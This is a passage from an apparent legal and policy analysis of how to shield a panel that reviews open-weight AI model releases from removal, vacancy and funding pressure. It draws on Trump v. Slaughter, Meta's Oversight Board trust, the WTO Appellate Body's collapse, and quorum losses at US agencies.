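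Another possible way around the president's removal power is to fill the panel with people who hold other posts that the president cannot take away. The dissent pointed to a 1790 commission that managed the national debt and included the chief justice and the vice president. Roberts replied that the president could have removed them from the commission while leaving them in their main jobs.

Congress should also plan for a court striking down the panel's removal protection. Courts that strike down a removal clause usually leave the rest of the statute in force, although the Slaughter majority did not decide that question for the FTC. A release panel might then keep its power to block models while the president could fire its members at will. Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have given agencies so much power if it had foreseen this, and noted that a president could veto any attempt to take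 the power back. Congress could write into the statute that the panel becomes advisory if a court removes its members' protection. In 2020 a group of justices wrote that courts should normally follow such instructions.

### Panels that only advise

Congress can still create independent bodies to help with its own work, as Roberts acknowledged. A panel that tested models and reported to Congress could probably have members whom the president may not dismiss. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has this protection and serves a single fifteen-year term. But Congress can remove him, and in 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. So a similar AI panel could publish its opinion of a model but could not stop its release.

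Protection for advisers inside an executive department is less certain. People who only give advice do not seem to exercise executive power under Roberts's test, but a president could argue that he is entitled to choose his own advisers. The Court has not settled the question.

The Supreme Court also has not settled the status of some officials outside the departments. One is Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress. The White House dismissed her in May 2025, a day after her office released a draft report on the use of copyrighted works to train AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has let her stay in office during her lawsuit but has not ruled on the merits.

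Congress can make the panel's advice harder to ignore. It could forbid the commerce secretary to approve a release until the panel's report had been public for thirty days, and require the secretary to give written reasons for disagreeing. The Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But if the law banned every release that the panel advised against, the advice would amount to a veto, and courts would probably treat the panel's members as officers, as they did with the health task force.

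### Voting rules and Senate confirmation

A quorum or supermajority rule leaves the president free to dismiss members but can make dismissals less useful. Suppose a full panel of five needs four votes to approve a release, and the president fires the two members who oppose it, leaving three who favor it. If the law requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the three cannot approve anything until the Senate confirms a replacement. If it requires only four-fifths of the members in office, they can approve the release immediately.

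The effect of dismissing members also depends on what happens when the panel cannot act. Some licensing laws approve an application automatically if the agency misses a deadline. If a release panel had a sixty-day deadline of this kind, a president could get a model released by dismissing enough members to break the quorum and waiting. The panel's statute should therefore ban publication until the panel approves it. That ban would let a president who dislikes open weights block every release by emptying two seats, which would be a serious burden on developers. But a blocked release is easier to correct than a mistaken one, because a later president can fill the seats.

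Quorum rules are fairly secure legally, and some agencies, including the National Transportation Safety Board, already have them. The legality of supermajority rules is less certain. The Congressional Research Service lists them among Congress's remaining options, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether a rule could be so demanding that it interferes with the president's control.

Senate confirmation is the most secure of these checks, since the Constitution requires it for principal officers and Congress may require it for inferior ones. It lets the Senate reject a nominee to succeed Brandt, but not prevent her dismissal. A president facing a hostile Senate might keep her because he could not get anyone he liked better confirmed. But he might also be content to leave her seat empty, so confirmation works best with a strict quorum.

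### State panels

The rule in Trump v. Slaughter limits only Congress, so each state can decide how far to protect its own officials. In 2015 Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, fired Erik Arneson, whom the previous governor had just appointed to a six-year term as head of the state's open-records office. The state's courts reinstated Arneson, reasoning that the legislature had meant the office to be independent of the governor. Other states' constitutions give governors more control, so how far a release panel's members could be protected from removal would vary by state.

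States don't always use this freedom. California's privacy agency has a five-member board, and the governor, the attorney general and the legislature's leaders share the appointments. Whoever appointed a member can remove her at will, so dividing the appointments does not protect any individual member from removal.

A state panel's authority is limited because Congress can override state AI laws. A developer could also argue that one state may not decide what people in other states can download. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork, most of which comes from other states, but that law covered only meat sold in California, while a state ban on publishing weights would affect people everywhere. Developers could argue against either a state or a federal panel that weights are a form of speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either argument for model weights.

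### Private panels

Congress cannot avoid the removal rule just by calling a panel private. The law that created the accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund* described it as a private nonprofit corporation, yet both sides accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

A truly private panel faces a different limit if its decisions have the force of federal law. Since 1936 the Supreme Court has refused to let Congress give private parties regulatory power over an industry. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy because the company was subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission, which made the final decisions. Proposals for private AI regulators must satisfy this rule. If a federal agency must be able to overrule the panel, the panel's members can have secure tenure but not the final say, like inferior officers who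 are protected from removal.

The developer can instead agree to be bound by a panel's decisions. It could sign a contract with the panel, or fund a trust that pays the members, and promise not to publish a model's weights without their approval. The Constitution's rules on presidential removal would not apply, so the agreement could give Brandt a nine-year term and a tribunal to hear any charge against her. No developer would have to sign, though, and one that did might later want to leave the agreement. The agreement would therefore have to give someone outside the company the right to seek a court order to block a forbidden release before it happens.

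## Meta's Oversight Board and its trust

Like any company that agrees to obey an outside panel, Meta, then called Facebook, had to decide who would pick, pay and be able to dismiss the members when it set up its Oversight Board. People whose posts Meta has removed can appeal to the board, and so can people who want someone else's post taken down. Five members usually hear a case, and Meta has promised to carry out the ruling unless that would break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's general policies, but Meta may reject these recommendations.

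No statute made Meta do this. The members' protections come entirely from private documents, so the board is a useful test of what a developer could offer a release panel. (Anthropic has a trust too, but its job is to choose some of the company's directors.)

### The chain from Meta to a board member

The board's members have contracts with Oversight Board LLC and are not Meta employees. The company pays them and hires their staff. A trust that Meta created in October 2019 owns the company. Meta is the trust's settlor, the party that creates and funds it. The trust's founding document is Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019).

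Three to six individual trustees make most of the decisions that affect the board's independence. A corporate trustee, which must be a bank or trust company, looks after the money and mostly follows their directions. Meta appoints all the trustees under the current trust agreement, which the Oversight Board (2025) publishes with amendments up to December 2025. The individual trustees automatically become the company's individual managers. The board's co-chairs are also managers and have a say over the budget and the choice of executive director, but they can't vote on removing a board member.

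| Position | Who chooses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Individual trustee | Meta | Meta, at certain times or after a formal accusation; the other trustees, at any time |
| Corporate trustee | Meta | The individual trustees by a large majority, if Meta consents |
| Individual manager | Nobody separately: the individual trustees hold the post | Whoever removes the person as a trustee |
| Board member | A majority of the board, then the individual managers | The individual managers, if the individual trustees consent |

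The main achievement of the design is that a Meta executive who dislikes a ruling cannot dismiss the board members who made it. However, Meta appoints the managers who can dismiss them.

### What "irrevocable" covers

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, such as the settlor's grandchildren, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Delaware law also allows a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of particular people. The Oversight Board's trust is of this kind, and its purpose is to fund and oversee independent review of decisions about content on online platforms. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, the Delaware statute provides for an enforcer who can take the trustees to court. Such a case would be hard to win, because a trustee is liable only for bad faith or reckless indifference to the trust's purpose, and the enforcer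 would need clear and convincing evidence of it.

The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot cancel it and take its money back, even if the board angers it. The trustees may wind up the trust if they decide it can no longer fulfil its purpose, but Meta and the trustees would then jointly choose organisations that protect free expression to receive the money. Most public panels have less protection, because a legislature can usually cut their budget for the coming year and sometimes for the current one.

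Meta can still change the terms of the trust if the individual trustees agree. It has no duty to make further gifts, except to cover some insurance premiums if the trust runs short. It can also swap the trust's assets for others that the trustees judge to be of equal value. The swap clause exists so that the tax authorities treat Meta as the owner of the assets. But its wording would also let Meta replace government bonds with its own shares, and the board's budget would then rise and fall with Meta's share price. There is no sign that Meta has tried this.

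The trust's irrevocability also does not make Meta follow the board's rulings. In the trust agreement, Meta says only that it intends to follow rulings on individual posts, but the bylaws, which the Oversight Board revised in June 2025, call those rulings binding. Meta can amend that part of the bylaws only with the individual managers' consent, and a change that takes away a power the board already has also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the board.

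A declared intention would be too weak for a release panel. Meta decides what happens to a post while the board considers an urgent case, which is tolerable because Meta can restore the post or take it down later. A developer with the same right over a model could publish the weights on the first day of the review and could not recall them, so a release trust's enforcer would need to be able to go to court that day.

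The developer would also have to give reviewers its test results. Meta may decline the board's requests for information if it decides that the board does not reasonably need the information, or that legal, privacy or safety concerns prevent sharing it. A developer with that discretion could withhold the results of an experiment that worried its own engineers.

### How members get and keep their seats

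Meta had the most influence at the start. Under the August 2023 version of the company's agreement (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta alone selected up to four first members, who became the co-chairs, and the managers had to appoint them within thirty days. Meta and the co-chairs then recruited the rest of the original board. Those members have voted on newcomers ever since, and any who joined in 2020 can stay until 2029 if they keep renewing.

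Today a membership committee of sitting board members finds and interviews candidates, and anyone can suggest a name through a public website. A candidate needs a majority vote of the board. The individual managers, whom Meta appoints, then have thirty days to appoint or reject the candidate. The board therefore co-opts its new members, subject to the managers' veto.

The managers can reject a candidate they expect to be troublesome, but they cannot appoint an ally whom the board has not chosen. A company that wanted to pack the board would have to win over a majority of the sitting members. It could more easily reject candidates until the board proposed someone acceptable, as a minister might with a shortlist.

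Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. Twice a year the membership committee lists the members who are due for renewal and want to continue. The managers review the list, and approval is automatic for everyone who has fulfilled her contract. In practice a member has close to a nine-year term, with a check on her work after the third and sixth years. The managers still judge whether she has fulfilled her contract, so they could exaggerate a few missed meetings to get rid of her. But they cannot simply let her term lapse, as the minister could with Brandt, the virologist in the earlier example.

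The board also does not publish the names of the five members who decide a standard case. It adopted this rule to keep members safe, but anonymity also makes it harder for Meta to blame any one of them. The staff assign members to these cases at random, except that one must come from the region the post mainly affects. Random assignment stops the staff from steering a difficult case to a lenient panel.

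A release panel could copy the random draw only if it had many more members than it needed for each case. The board has about twenty members, so it can conceal which five sat. If a release panel had just five, everyone would know who heard the case, and the panel could keep only the votes secret. The board's anonymity is also incomplete, because colleagues and staff know who sat, and the co-chairs run the company alongside Meta's appointees.

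### The same people decide twice

The bylaws allow the managers to remove a member before her term ends only if she has broken the code of conduct. They also state that members "will not be removed due to content decisions they have made". The charter, which Facebook wrote in 2019 to set out the board's powers, contains the same protection. Many American commissioners lacked protection this explicit even before *Trump v. Slaughter*.

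The code covers conflicts of interest, gifts, contact with government officials, outside work, harassment, confidential information and public communications. Most of these have little to do with how a member rules, but the rules on communication are riskier. Members promise to keep deliberations confidential, to issue only joint statements about decisions and to pass press enquiries to the executive director. If Brandt sat on a release panel with the same rules and told a journalist why she had voted against a model, she might have broken the code even if everything she said was accurate. Managers who disliked her vote would then have a permitted reason to remove her, and it would be hard to show that they had removed her for the vote itself, which is forbidden.

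Two-thirds of the other board members can vote to remove a member, but the managers must approve the removal. The managers can also remove a member without a board vote, on their own initiative or after a complaint from the executive director or a member of the public. Both routes require the individual trustees' consent.

The individual trustees and the individual managers are the same people, so they would vote as managers to remove Brandt and then decide as trustees whether to consent to the removal. Their consent has some legal value, since they owe duties to the trust's purpose and would have to answer for a removal made in bad faith. But it does not bring in anyone who has not already judged the evidence, and the clause does not send the case to an outside tribunal.

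The same people can also rewrite the code of conduct. They need Meta's agreement to change the rules on conflicts of interest, contact with officials and disqualification, but not to change the rules on confidentiality or communications. They could therefore create a new offence, decide that a member had committed it and approve her removal.

The ranking of the documents creates another weakness. If they conflict, the trust agreement prevails, followed by the company agreement, the charter and finally the bylaws. The 2023 version of the company agreement let the managers end a member's contract if she had not met her responsibilities under the contract, the charter, the bylaws or the company agreement. Those grounds are much wider than a breach of the code. The managers were to be guided by the charter and bylaws, so a court might still limit removal to breaches of the code. But the trustees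 can amend the company agreement at any time without asking the board. A release trust should put the grounds for removal in its highest-ranking document, where the people who apply them cannot change them alone.

The managers can also punish a member without removing her from the board. The board has three to five co-chairs, who call its meetings, lead its committees and decide whether to take urgent cases from Meta. The managers can refuse to appoint a co-chair, refuse her a second term or remove her from the post, and the bylaws list no grounds for doing so. Losing the post would take away much of her influence over the board.

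### Meta's hold on the trustees

The members' protections therefore depend on the trustees' willingness to resist Meta. In 2025 the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* page listed six trustees, including Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School. People with such reputations would lose a lot by helping Meta punish a member. The chair, Stephen Neal, was also on Nvidia's board. That hardly matters in a dispute about a Facebook post, but it would be a serious conflict in a trust overseeing open-weight releases, in which Nvidia has an interest.

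Still, a trustee is supposed to protect the Oversight Board but depends partly on Meta for her income, so she has something to lose by displeasing the company. The job pays $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, before adjusting for inflation since 2019. A first term lasts two years and later terms last three, with no limit on the number of terms. Meta can direct a trustee to resign "with or without cause" during certain periods.

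Meta already had a power of this kind in the October 2020 version of the agreement (Facebook, 2020) and in the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023). Those versions gave it one six-month window for each term, around the time the term ended. The current agreement gives it the last six months of every term and also a period at the start of each later term. The published text gives the length of that second period as "sixtwelve (612)" months, evidently because someone changed six to twelve without deleting the old number. The agreement has been amended only once since its restatement in June 2025, so the change almost certainly dates from that amendment, in December 2025.

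Meta can now dismiss a trustee without cause during 18 months of a three-year term, up from 12 under the June 2025 text and 6 under the 2023 text. A new trustee is protected for her first 18 months. Meta can then dismiss her without cause during the next 18, which cover the last six months of her first term and the first twelve of her second, and the pattern repeats. If six trustees in later terms had evenly spaced starting dates, Meta could dismiss about three of them at any time, compared with one under the 2023 text.

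The agreement does not require the trustees' start dates to be evenly spread. If all six started together, Meta could direct them all to resign in the same month and appoint their successors itself. Meta might not need to replace all six, because it names the chair, whose vote usually decides when the trustees split evenly. Three trustees willing to side with Meta, including the chair, would be enough for most decisions.

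Other changes between the 2023 and 2025 texts point in different directions.

| Rule | August 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most individual trustees allowed | 11 | 6 |
| When Meta can end a trustee's service without cause | Six months per term | The last six months of each term, and the first twelve of each later term |
| How Meta can replace the chair | With the corporate trustee's consent, and only for breaking the rules of the role | For any reason, if a majority of the other individual trustees consent |
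| Who else can remove a trustee | The corporate trustee, with the other trustees' consent | A majority of the individual trustees |
| Who must agree to amend the trust | The individual trustees, Meta and the corporate trustee | The individual trustees and Meta, plus the corporate trustee if its duties grow |

The lower limit on the number of trustees helps them. In 2023 six people were serving and the limit was eleven, so Meta could have added five new trustees at once. Now it has to wait for a vacancy or create one. The co-chairs also gained a vote in managing the company; in 2023 they only had a right to be consulted about senior staff. However, the corporate trustee lost its veto over most amendments. It was never a strong safeguard, since Meta chose it, but it was at least a separate institution that had to sign.

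Outside the windows, Meta can still remove a trustee who has been formally accused of gross negligence, willful misconduct, reckless indifference or a crime of moral turpitude (roughly, a seriously dishonest or depraved one). A complaint to the police or another law enforcement authority in any country is enough. Meta does not have to believe the complaint or wait for an investigation. The clause also does not exclude complaints by Meta's own employees.

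The standard of proof for removing a trustee is close to zero, whereas the EU's judges required "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct before Latvia could even suspend its central bank governor. A complaint from an angry user who lost an appeal to the board could supply the grounds for removal, and so could one from a government that resented a ruling about its propaganda. Meta might well ignore such a complaint, but the trustee would have to rely on Meta's goodwill.

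Meta has a reasonable argument for keeping some control. It provided the money, and trustees who chose their own successors would answer to nobody if they wasted it. But the other trustees can already remove a colleague at any time, and Meta can have the accounts audited and investigate suspected fraud. Since these safeguards can deal with a dishonest or lazy trustee, a power for Meta to dismiss trustees without cause is useful mainly against one who has done nothing seriously wrong.

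Meta can also block fixes to the design. Any change to the trust agreement requires its consent, and any change to the charter requires both its consent and that of a majority of the board. The trustees could not, for example, abolish the resignation windows on their own. They also need Meta's permission to approve an investment plan, move the money to a similar trust or replace the corporate trustee.

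The trust agreement lets Meta permanently give up any of its powers by written notice. If Meta gave up the power to end trustees' service without cause, a later chief executive could not take it back alone. A developer that copied this trust could give up the same power on the day it signed the agreement.

There is little evidence so far of how Meta uses its power over the trustees. The same six people were trustees in August 2023 and June 2025, which suggests that Meta was not replacing them freely. But it may also mean that the trustees had not done anything Meta would want to punish, as may be the case with commissioners who are never fired.

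### Paying for the board

Meta promised $130 million for the Oversight Board in 2019, added $150 million in 2022 and made a further pledge in 2024. In 2026 the board faced cuts, and Meta had reportedly discussed ending its support after 2028. Then, in May, Meta provided more money. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, called it a "top-up" that would secure the board's operations through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, put the amount at $13 million.

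Meta's gifts to the trust have become much smaller. The first was meant to last about six years, or roughly $22 million a year. At that rate, the $13 million top-up would last about seven months. The trust also had money left from earlier gifts, so the top-up alone does not measure the board's budget.

The bylaws commit Meta to funding the trust in advance for "at least six (6) years". That period ended in October 2025, if counted from the trust's creation. The individual trustees can recommend that Meta give more, but Meta may refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion". Meta may also consider the annual reports on the board's effectiveness in deciding, which gives the board a reason to seem useful to Meta.

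Board members' terms are less secure if the funding guarantee ends before they do. Someone who joins the board in December 2026 gets a term that ends in December 2029, a year after the secured funding runs out. She could not lose her seat over a content decision during that term. But if Meta stopped paying, the whole board could lose their jobs without being accused of wrongdoing, much as Hungary's data protection supervisor did when parliament replaced his office.

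The board could become less dependent on Meta, its only funder, if other companies paid for its services. Some members argue that their years of interpreting Meta's rules would help them advise companies that make generative AI. But Quartz (2026) reported that this work would require changes to the board's legal documents, and that it was unclear whether Meta would allow it. The trust's purpose extends to "one or more online platforms", which already allows some other customers. That phrase is hard to read as covering decisions about publishing model weights, and Meta could veto an amendment that added them.

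### Criticism from a board that Meta pays for

Dependence on Meta does not seem to have made the board timid. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The board sharply criticized the changes in public that April. It was still criticizing Meta in September and October 2026, a few months after the top-up, when it had no funding secured beyond 2028.

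This record is evidence against the simplest concern, that a company will not pay for criticism. Meta renewed the board's funding after a public rebuke, and the board kept speaking out afterward. The members' protections may partly explain this, since Meta could not dismiss the members who wrote the April statement.

But Meta loses fairly little by tolerating criticism. The board exists partly to persuade the public that somebody independent checks the company's decisions, and it couldn't do that if it always agreed with Meta. Its binding rulings concern particular posts, so when Meta changed the rules for everyone in January 2025, the board could only object afterwards. In a review of its first five years, the board acknowledged "frustrations" with its arm's-length role, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits ‘frustrations’ in oversight work* (2025).

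MediaPost reported that Meta has carried out about three-quarters of the more than 300 recommendations the board made between 2020 and 2025. This figure counts a clearer notice to users the same as a costly policy change, and it leaves out recommendations that members never made because they expected Meta to refuse. A committee of the board chooses cases by majority vote, so a cautious committee could avoid the subjects most likely to endanger the board's funding, and outsiders would see only the cases it took.

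Blocking an open-weight release would hurt a developer far more than having to restore a post hurts Meta. Under a copy of Meta's trust, the developer could not dismiss Brandt for voting to block it, but it could wait for the next window, replace the trustees who had supported her and decline to renew the funding. Meta may never have considered doing this to its own board, but the board cannot stop a product launch, so Meta has never had to choose between obeying the board and launching a product.

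## Vacancies, budgets and abolition

Meta could shut down its Oversight Board by letting its funding run out, without removing any members. A government can likewise let a public panel's funding run out. It can also leave seats empty, appoint enough new members to outvote the current ones, or take away the panel's cases. For-cause protection does not prevent any of this, because none of these steps dismisses a member.

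### How the WTO's appeal court emptied

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes between countries in two stages. First, a panel of experts chosen for the case issues a ruling. Either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal, according to METI's *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, a Japanese government paper. Its members serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. The WTO's member countries fill seats by consensus, so any one country can block a candidate.

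In May 2016 the United States blocked a second term on the WTO's Appellate Body for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean trade lawyer. It complained that his opinions contained "abstract discussions" that exceeded the court's mandate (Hart and Murrill, *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, 2021). Chang had made those rulings jointly with colleagues, who could now see that they might be blocked too. The European Union and legal scholars warned that the veto threatened the court's impartiality (Financial Times, *US accused of undermining WTO*, 2016). That October, Brazil, India, South Korea and Mexico proposed single terms for members. The United States refused to "fix something we don't agree is a problem" (Raja, 2016).

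Single terms would have protected later members in Chang's position, but they would not have kept the court working. WTO members filled his seat before President Obama left office, and then the Trump administration blocked every appointment and reappointment as terms ran out. One member resigned in 2017 to become South Korea's trade minister. By late 2018 only three members were left. Two members' terms ended on 10 December 2019, and from the next day the court could not decide appeals. The last member, Zhao Hong of China, left on 30 November 2020, according to Wu's *‘Painful’ exit of Chinese member leaves WTO appeals body without a judge*.

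The court's rules let departing members finish the appeals they had already started. The Lowy Institute pointed out at the time that this rule became useless when one of the two members who left in December 2019 declined to stay on. The United States had also objected to the rule, arguing that only the member countries could extend anyone's service.

The WTO's appeals court has no judges, so an appeal now stops a ruling from taking effect. Unless both sides accept the first ruling as final, the WTO cannot adopt it or authorize the winner to retaliate. A losing country can therefore block both by appealing. The United States did this in February 2026, after a panel upheld a Chinese complaint about American tax credits, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026). The European Union, which wants the court restored, had also appealed a ruling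 in a steel dispute with Indonesia, though it had asked Indonesia to accept arbitration instead.

The American complaints have some substance. The court often missed its 90-day deadline, and other countries shared some of the concerns. The Biden administration also kept up the block. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Some countries have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators in the meantime, but the agreement binds only those that joined. The block may have begun as a way to win reforms, but according to Third World Network, by April 2026 the United States doubted that even a reformed system would be viable.

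How long such a boycott takes to disable a panel depends on the quorum. If a panel has n seats, evenly staggered terms of T years and a quorum of q, and nobody fills the vacancies, it loses its quorum when n − q + 1 seats are empty, which takes (n − q + 1)T/n years. For the Appellate Body, that is 5 × 4/7, or about 2.9 years. Its terms were not evenly spaced, but the actual interval from Trump's inauguration to the loss of the quorum was also about 2.9 years.

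Without new appointments, a nine-member panel with staggered nine-year terms and a quorum of five would keep its quorum for five years, longer than one presidential term. If 10 per cent of members also left early each year, the expected membership would fall below five after about two and a half years. A quorum of three would keep the panel working longer, but two members could then approve a model's release.

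### One dismissal at the labor board

A panel can lose its quorum much faster when some seats are already vacant. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which settles disputes over union elections in the United States, has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. Taft's *Agency Update* reports that two seats were empty in January 2025 because terms had expired and the Senate had delayed a confirmation. On 27 January Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, which left the board one member short of a quorum. A judge briefly reinstated her, but the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand during her lawsuit. Another member's term ended in August, leaving only one member.

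After Trump fired Wilcox, the board could not rule on employers' appeals against union elections. An employer could refuse to bargain until it did, as OnLabor's *A Labor Agency With No Labor Board* explains. The Reuters reporters Kruzel and Wiessner found at least 50 such appeals after the firing, involving more than 2,600 workers. Up to the end of August, companies filed them at more than twice the previous year's rate. One came from Whole Foods, whose Philadelphia workers had voted to unionize on the day of the firing.

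The NLRB's acting general counsel said its work had "largely been unaffected". That was fair for routine cases, since regional offices kept certifying elections. According to *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (Stella, 2026), the Election Assistance Commission also kept up much of its core work after Trump fired its members in July 2026. Staff can run tests and answer questions without commissioners, but they could not do a release panel's main job, which is to vote.

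The Senate confirmed two new members of the NLRB on 18 December 2025, and they took office on 7 January 2026 with a backlog of hundreds of cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026). The board nearly lost its quorum again that summer. The Senate reconfirmed David Prouty twenty days before his term ended and just ahead of a five-week recess, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

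### Who gains when nobody can rule

A default rule determines what happens to an application if the panel does not decide it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity and gas sales between American states, had two opposite defaults when it lost its quorum in February 2017. It could no longer approve gas pipelines, so their builders had to wait. But some new rates that companies filed could take effect automatically, without refund protection for customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*.

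On its last day with a quorum, FERC gave its staff the power to stop such rates from taking effect automatically (*Commission Delegates Authority to Staff in Absence of Quorum*, 2017). Staff could also let a rate take effect subject to a later refund. JD Supra's *The Validity of Substantive Delegation Orders by FERC Staff* questioned whether the more substantive staff decisions would survive in court. A release panel could similarly let its staff block releases but not approve them, because no later remedy like a refund can undo a model's publication.

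In 2016 Congress reversed the default for new chemicals. Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer could start production if the EPA took no action within 90 days, according to Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*. The EPA must now make a finding on each chemical before it reaches the market. If the agency misses the deadline, it refunds the fee but still has to decide, as EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016) explains. Requiring approval causes delays. White (2026), testifying for the chemical industry, said that more than 90 per cent of active reviews had passed the deadline and over 60 per cent had been pending for more than a year, though the industry has an interest in making the delays look bad.

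Suppose a five-member release panel is down to two members, too few for a quorum, when a developer applies to publish a model's weights. One of the two is Brandt, the virologist from the earlier examples, and she thinks the model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

If the law bans release without approval, the weights stay private and the developer loses customers while it waits. Its competitors with closed models gain, so they have a reason to lobby against new appointments.

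If the law allows release unless the panel objects within 60 days, Brandt can publish her worries but cannot stop the developer from releasing the weights on day 61. Vacancies therefore help the developer. A minister who wants a particular model released needs to deprive the panel of a quorum for only 60 days, whereas one who wants to block open models under an approval rule must keep the panel empty for years. If a release panel lacked a quorum for 345 days, roughly as long as the labor board did, every model submitted in the first 285 days would be released without a ruling.

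The better default depends on which models are waiting for review. Let c be the loss from holding back a safe model until the panel recovers, H the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and p the share of waiting models that are dangerous. The average loss per model is (1 − p)c under blocking and pH under allowing, so blocking is better whenever p is above c/(c + H). If H is a hundred times c, the threshold is about 1 per cent. For small models far behind the frontier, p may well be below the threshold, so an objection rule would be reasonable for them.

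A ban also needs somebody to enforce it. Weeks before the November 2026 elections, the Federal Election Commission had two members left and could not enforce campaign finance law, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). If only the release panel could penalize unauthorized publication, developers could publish without approval and go unpunished whenever the panel was empty, so courts need to be able to act without it. A refusal should also stay in force during any appeal, or a developer could block it by appealing to a body with no members, as countries do at the WTO.

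American proposals differ on whether companies may release a model by default. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a Senate bill that would give the National Security Agency 21 days' access to a model before release but no power to refuse it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes another bill, which would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation program. Officials have sometimes acted as if approval were already necessary. OpenAI held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6 until the administration gave it a "green light" in July 2026, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. No statute set a deadline for the officials' decision.

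### Filling seats that others leave empty

The most direct answer to a boycott is fallback appointment, in which someone else fills a seat after a deadline. The WTO uses it for the panels that first hear disputes, but had no such rule for its Appellate Body. If the two countries in a dispute cannot agree on a panel's members within twenty days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them.

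A law could let a national science academy fill any release panel seat that a minister has left empty for 90 days. This would give the power to appoint to people whom voters cannot remove. Legislators who preferred the academy's likely choice could also delay confirming the minister's nominee until the deadline passed. The US Constitution rules out such a fallback for principal officers, but Congress could let a court appoint inferior officers, as it did with the independent counsel.

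Holdover service, in which members stay on after their terms expire until successors are appointed, is cheaper and keeps experienced people at work. But a member may refuse to stay, as happened at the WTO Appellate Body in Geneva. Holdover service can cover a delay of a few months in appointing a successor, but not a sustained refusal to appoint one.

Reserve members would be more dependable if the same authorities appointed them in the same way as regular members. With three reserves, a five-member panel with a quorum of three would stop working only after six people had left. The reserves would need pay, access to confidential test results and the same limits on owning shares and taking later jobs, even though some might never vote. Their terms also expire, so reserves only delay the effect of a boycott.

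### Adding seats

An appointing authority that can add seats to a panel can fill them with allies and outvote the existing members instead of waiting for them to leave. If m of the panel's n members already support the authority, it gains a majority by adding more than n − 2m allies. For example, if a five-member panel votes three to two against a minister, the minister needs only two new members to get four votes out of seven. On a nine-member panel with no allies, the minister would need ten.

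Hungary's parliament enlarged the country's Constitutional Court from eleven judges to fifteen in 2011, when the governing alliance had enough votes to choose the new judges alone. Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan to add up to six justices to the US Supreme Court failed, even though his party controlled the Senate. A statute can fix the number of seats and delay any increase until after the next election. With these limits, the panel cannot grow quickly if applications double, although reserve members could take some of the work.

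### Money and staff

It is hard to tell whether a budget cut is punishment, as the nuclear commission's shrinking workforce showed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding was vulnerable even though the bureau could draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap, without asking Congress every year. In February 2025 its acting director, a member of Trump's cabinet, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter. That July Congress cut the cap by nearly half.

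Funding paid in advance would have to sit in an account that the panel controls. For a panel costing $30 million a year, six years of funding would require $180 million at the start, and the legislature could not easily recover it if the panel proved wasteful. The panel might also grow cautious as the money ran down, much like a member hoping for reappointment, so the next payment should be due at least two years before the previous one runs out. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a June 2026 proposal to give the federal AI testing center $300 million over three years, which is less than one presidential term.

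Developers could fund the panel through a levy instead. Charging for each application would make the panel depend on the companies it reviews, and a refund for late rulings, like the EPA's, would reward it for rushing. An annual levy avoids both problems if every large developer pays it, whether or not they submit an application. But it does not protect the panel if legislators control the spending. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it may spend.

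Choosing what to tax is awkward. A levy on revenue would make companies that sell closed models pay most of the cost of reviewing their competitors' free models, while a levy on computing power would fall heavily on open-weight developers that earn little from their models.

### Cases, information and mandate

A panel with secure members and plenty of money can still have nothing to decide. The US biosecurity board went more than a year and a half without a meeting because officials did not call one. Developers should therefore apply directly to a release panel, so that no minister decides which models it reviews. Requiring the panel's approval before release gives them a reason to apply.

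The default also affects how promptly developers share information. If a release needs the panel's approval, withholding a worrying test result only delays the developer. If a release can proceed unless the panel objects by a deadline, the developer gains by answering questions slowly, so the review period should start only when the file is complete. Panel members could abuse this rule by requesting more tests indefinitely, so a developer should be able to ask a court to decide whether its file is complete.

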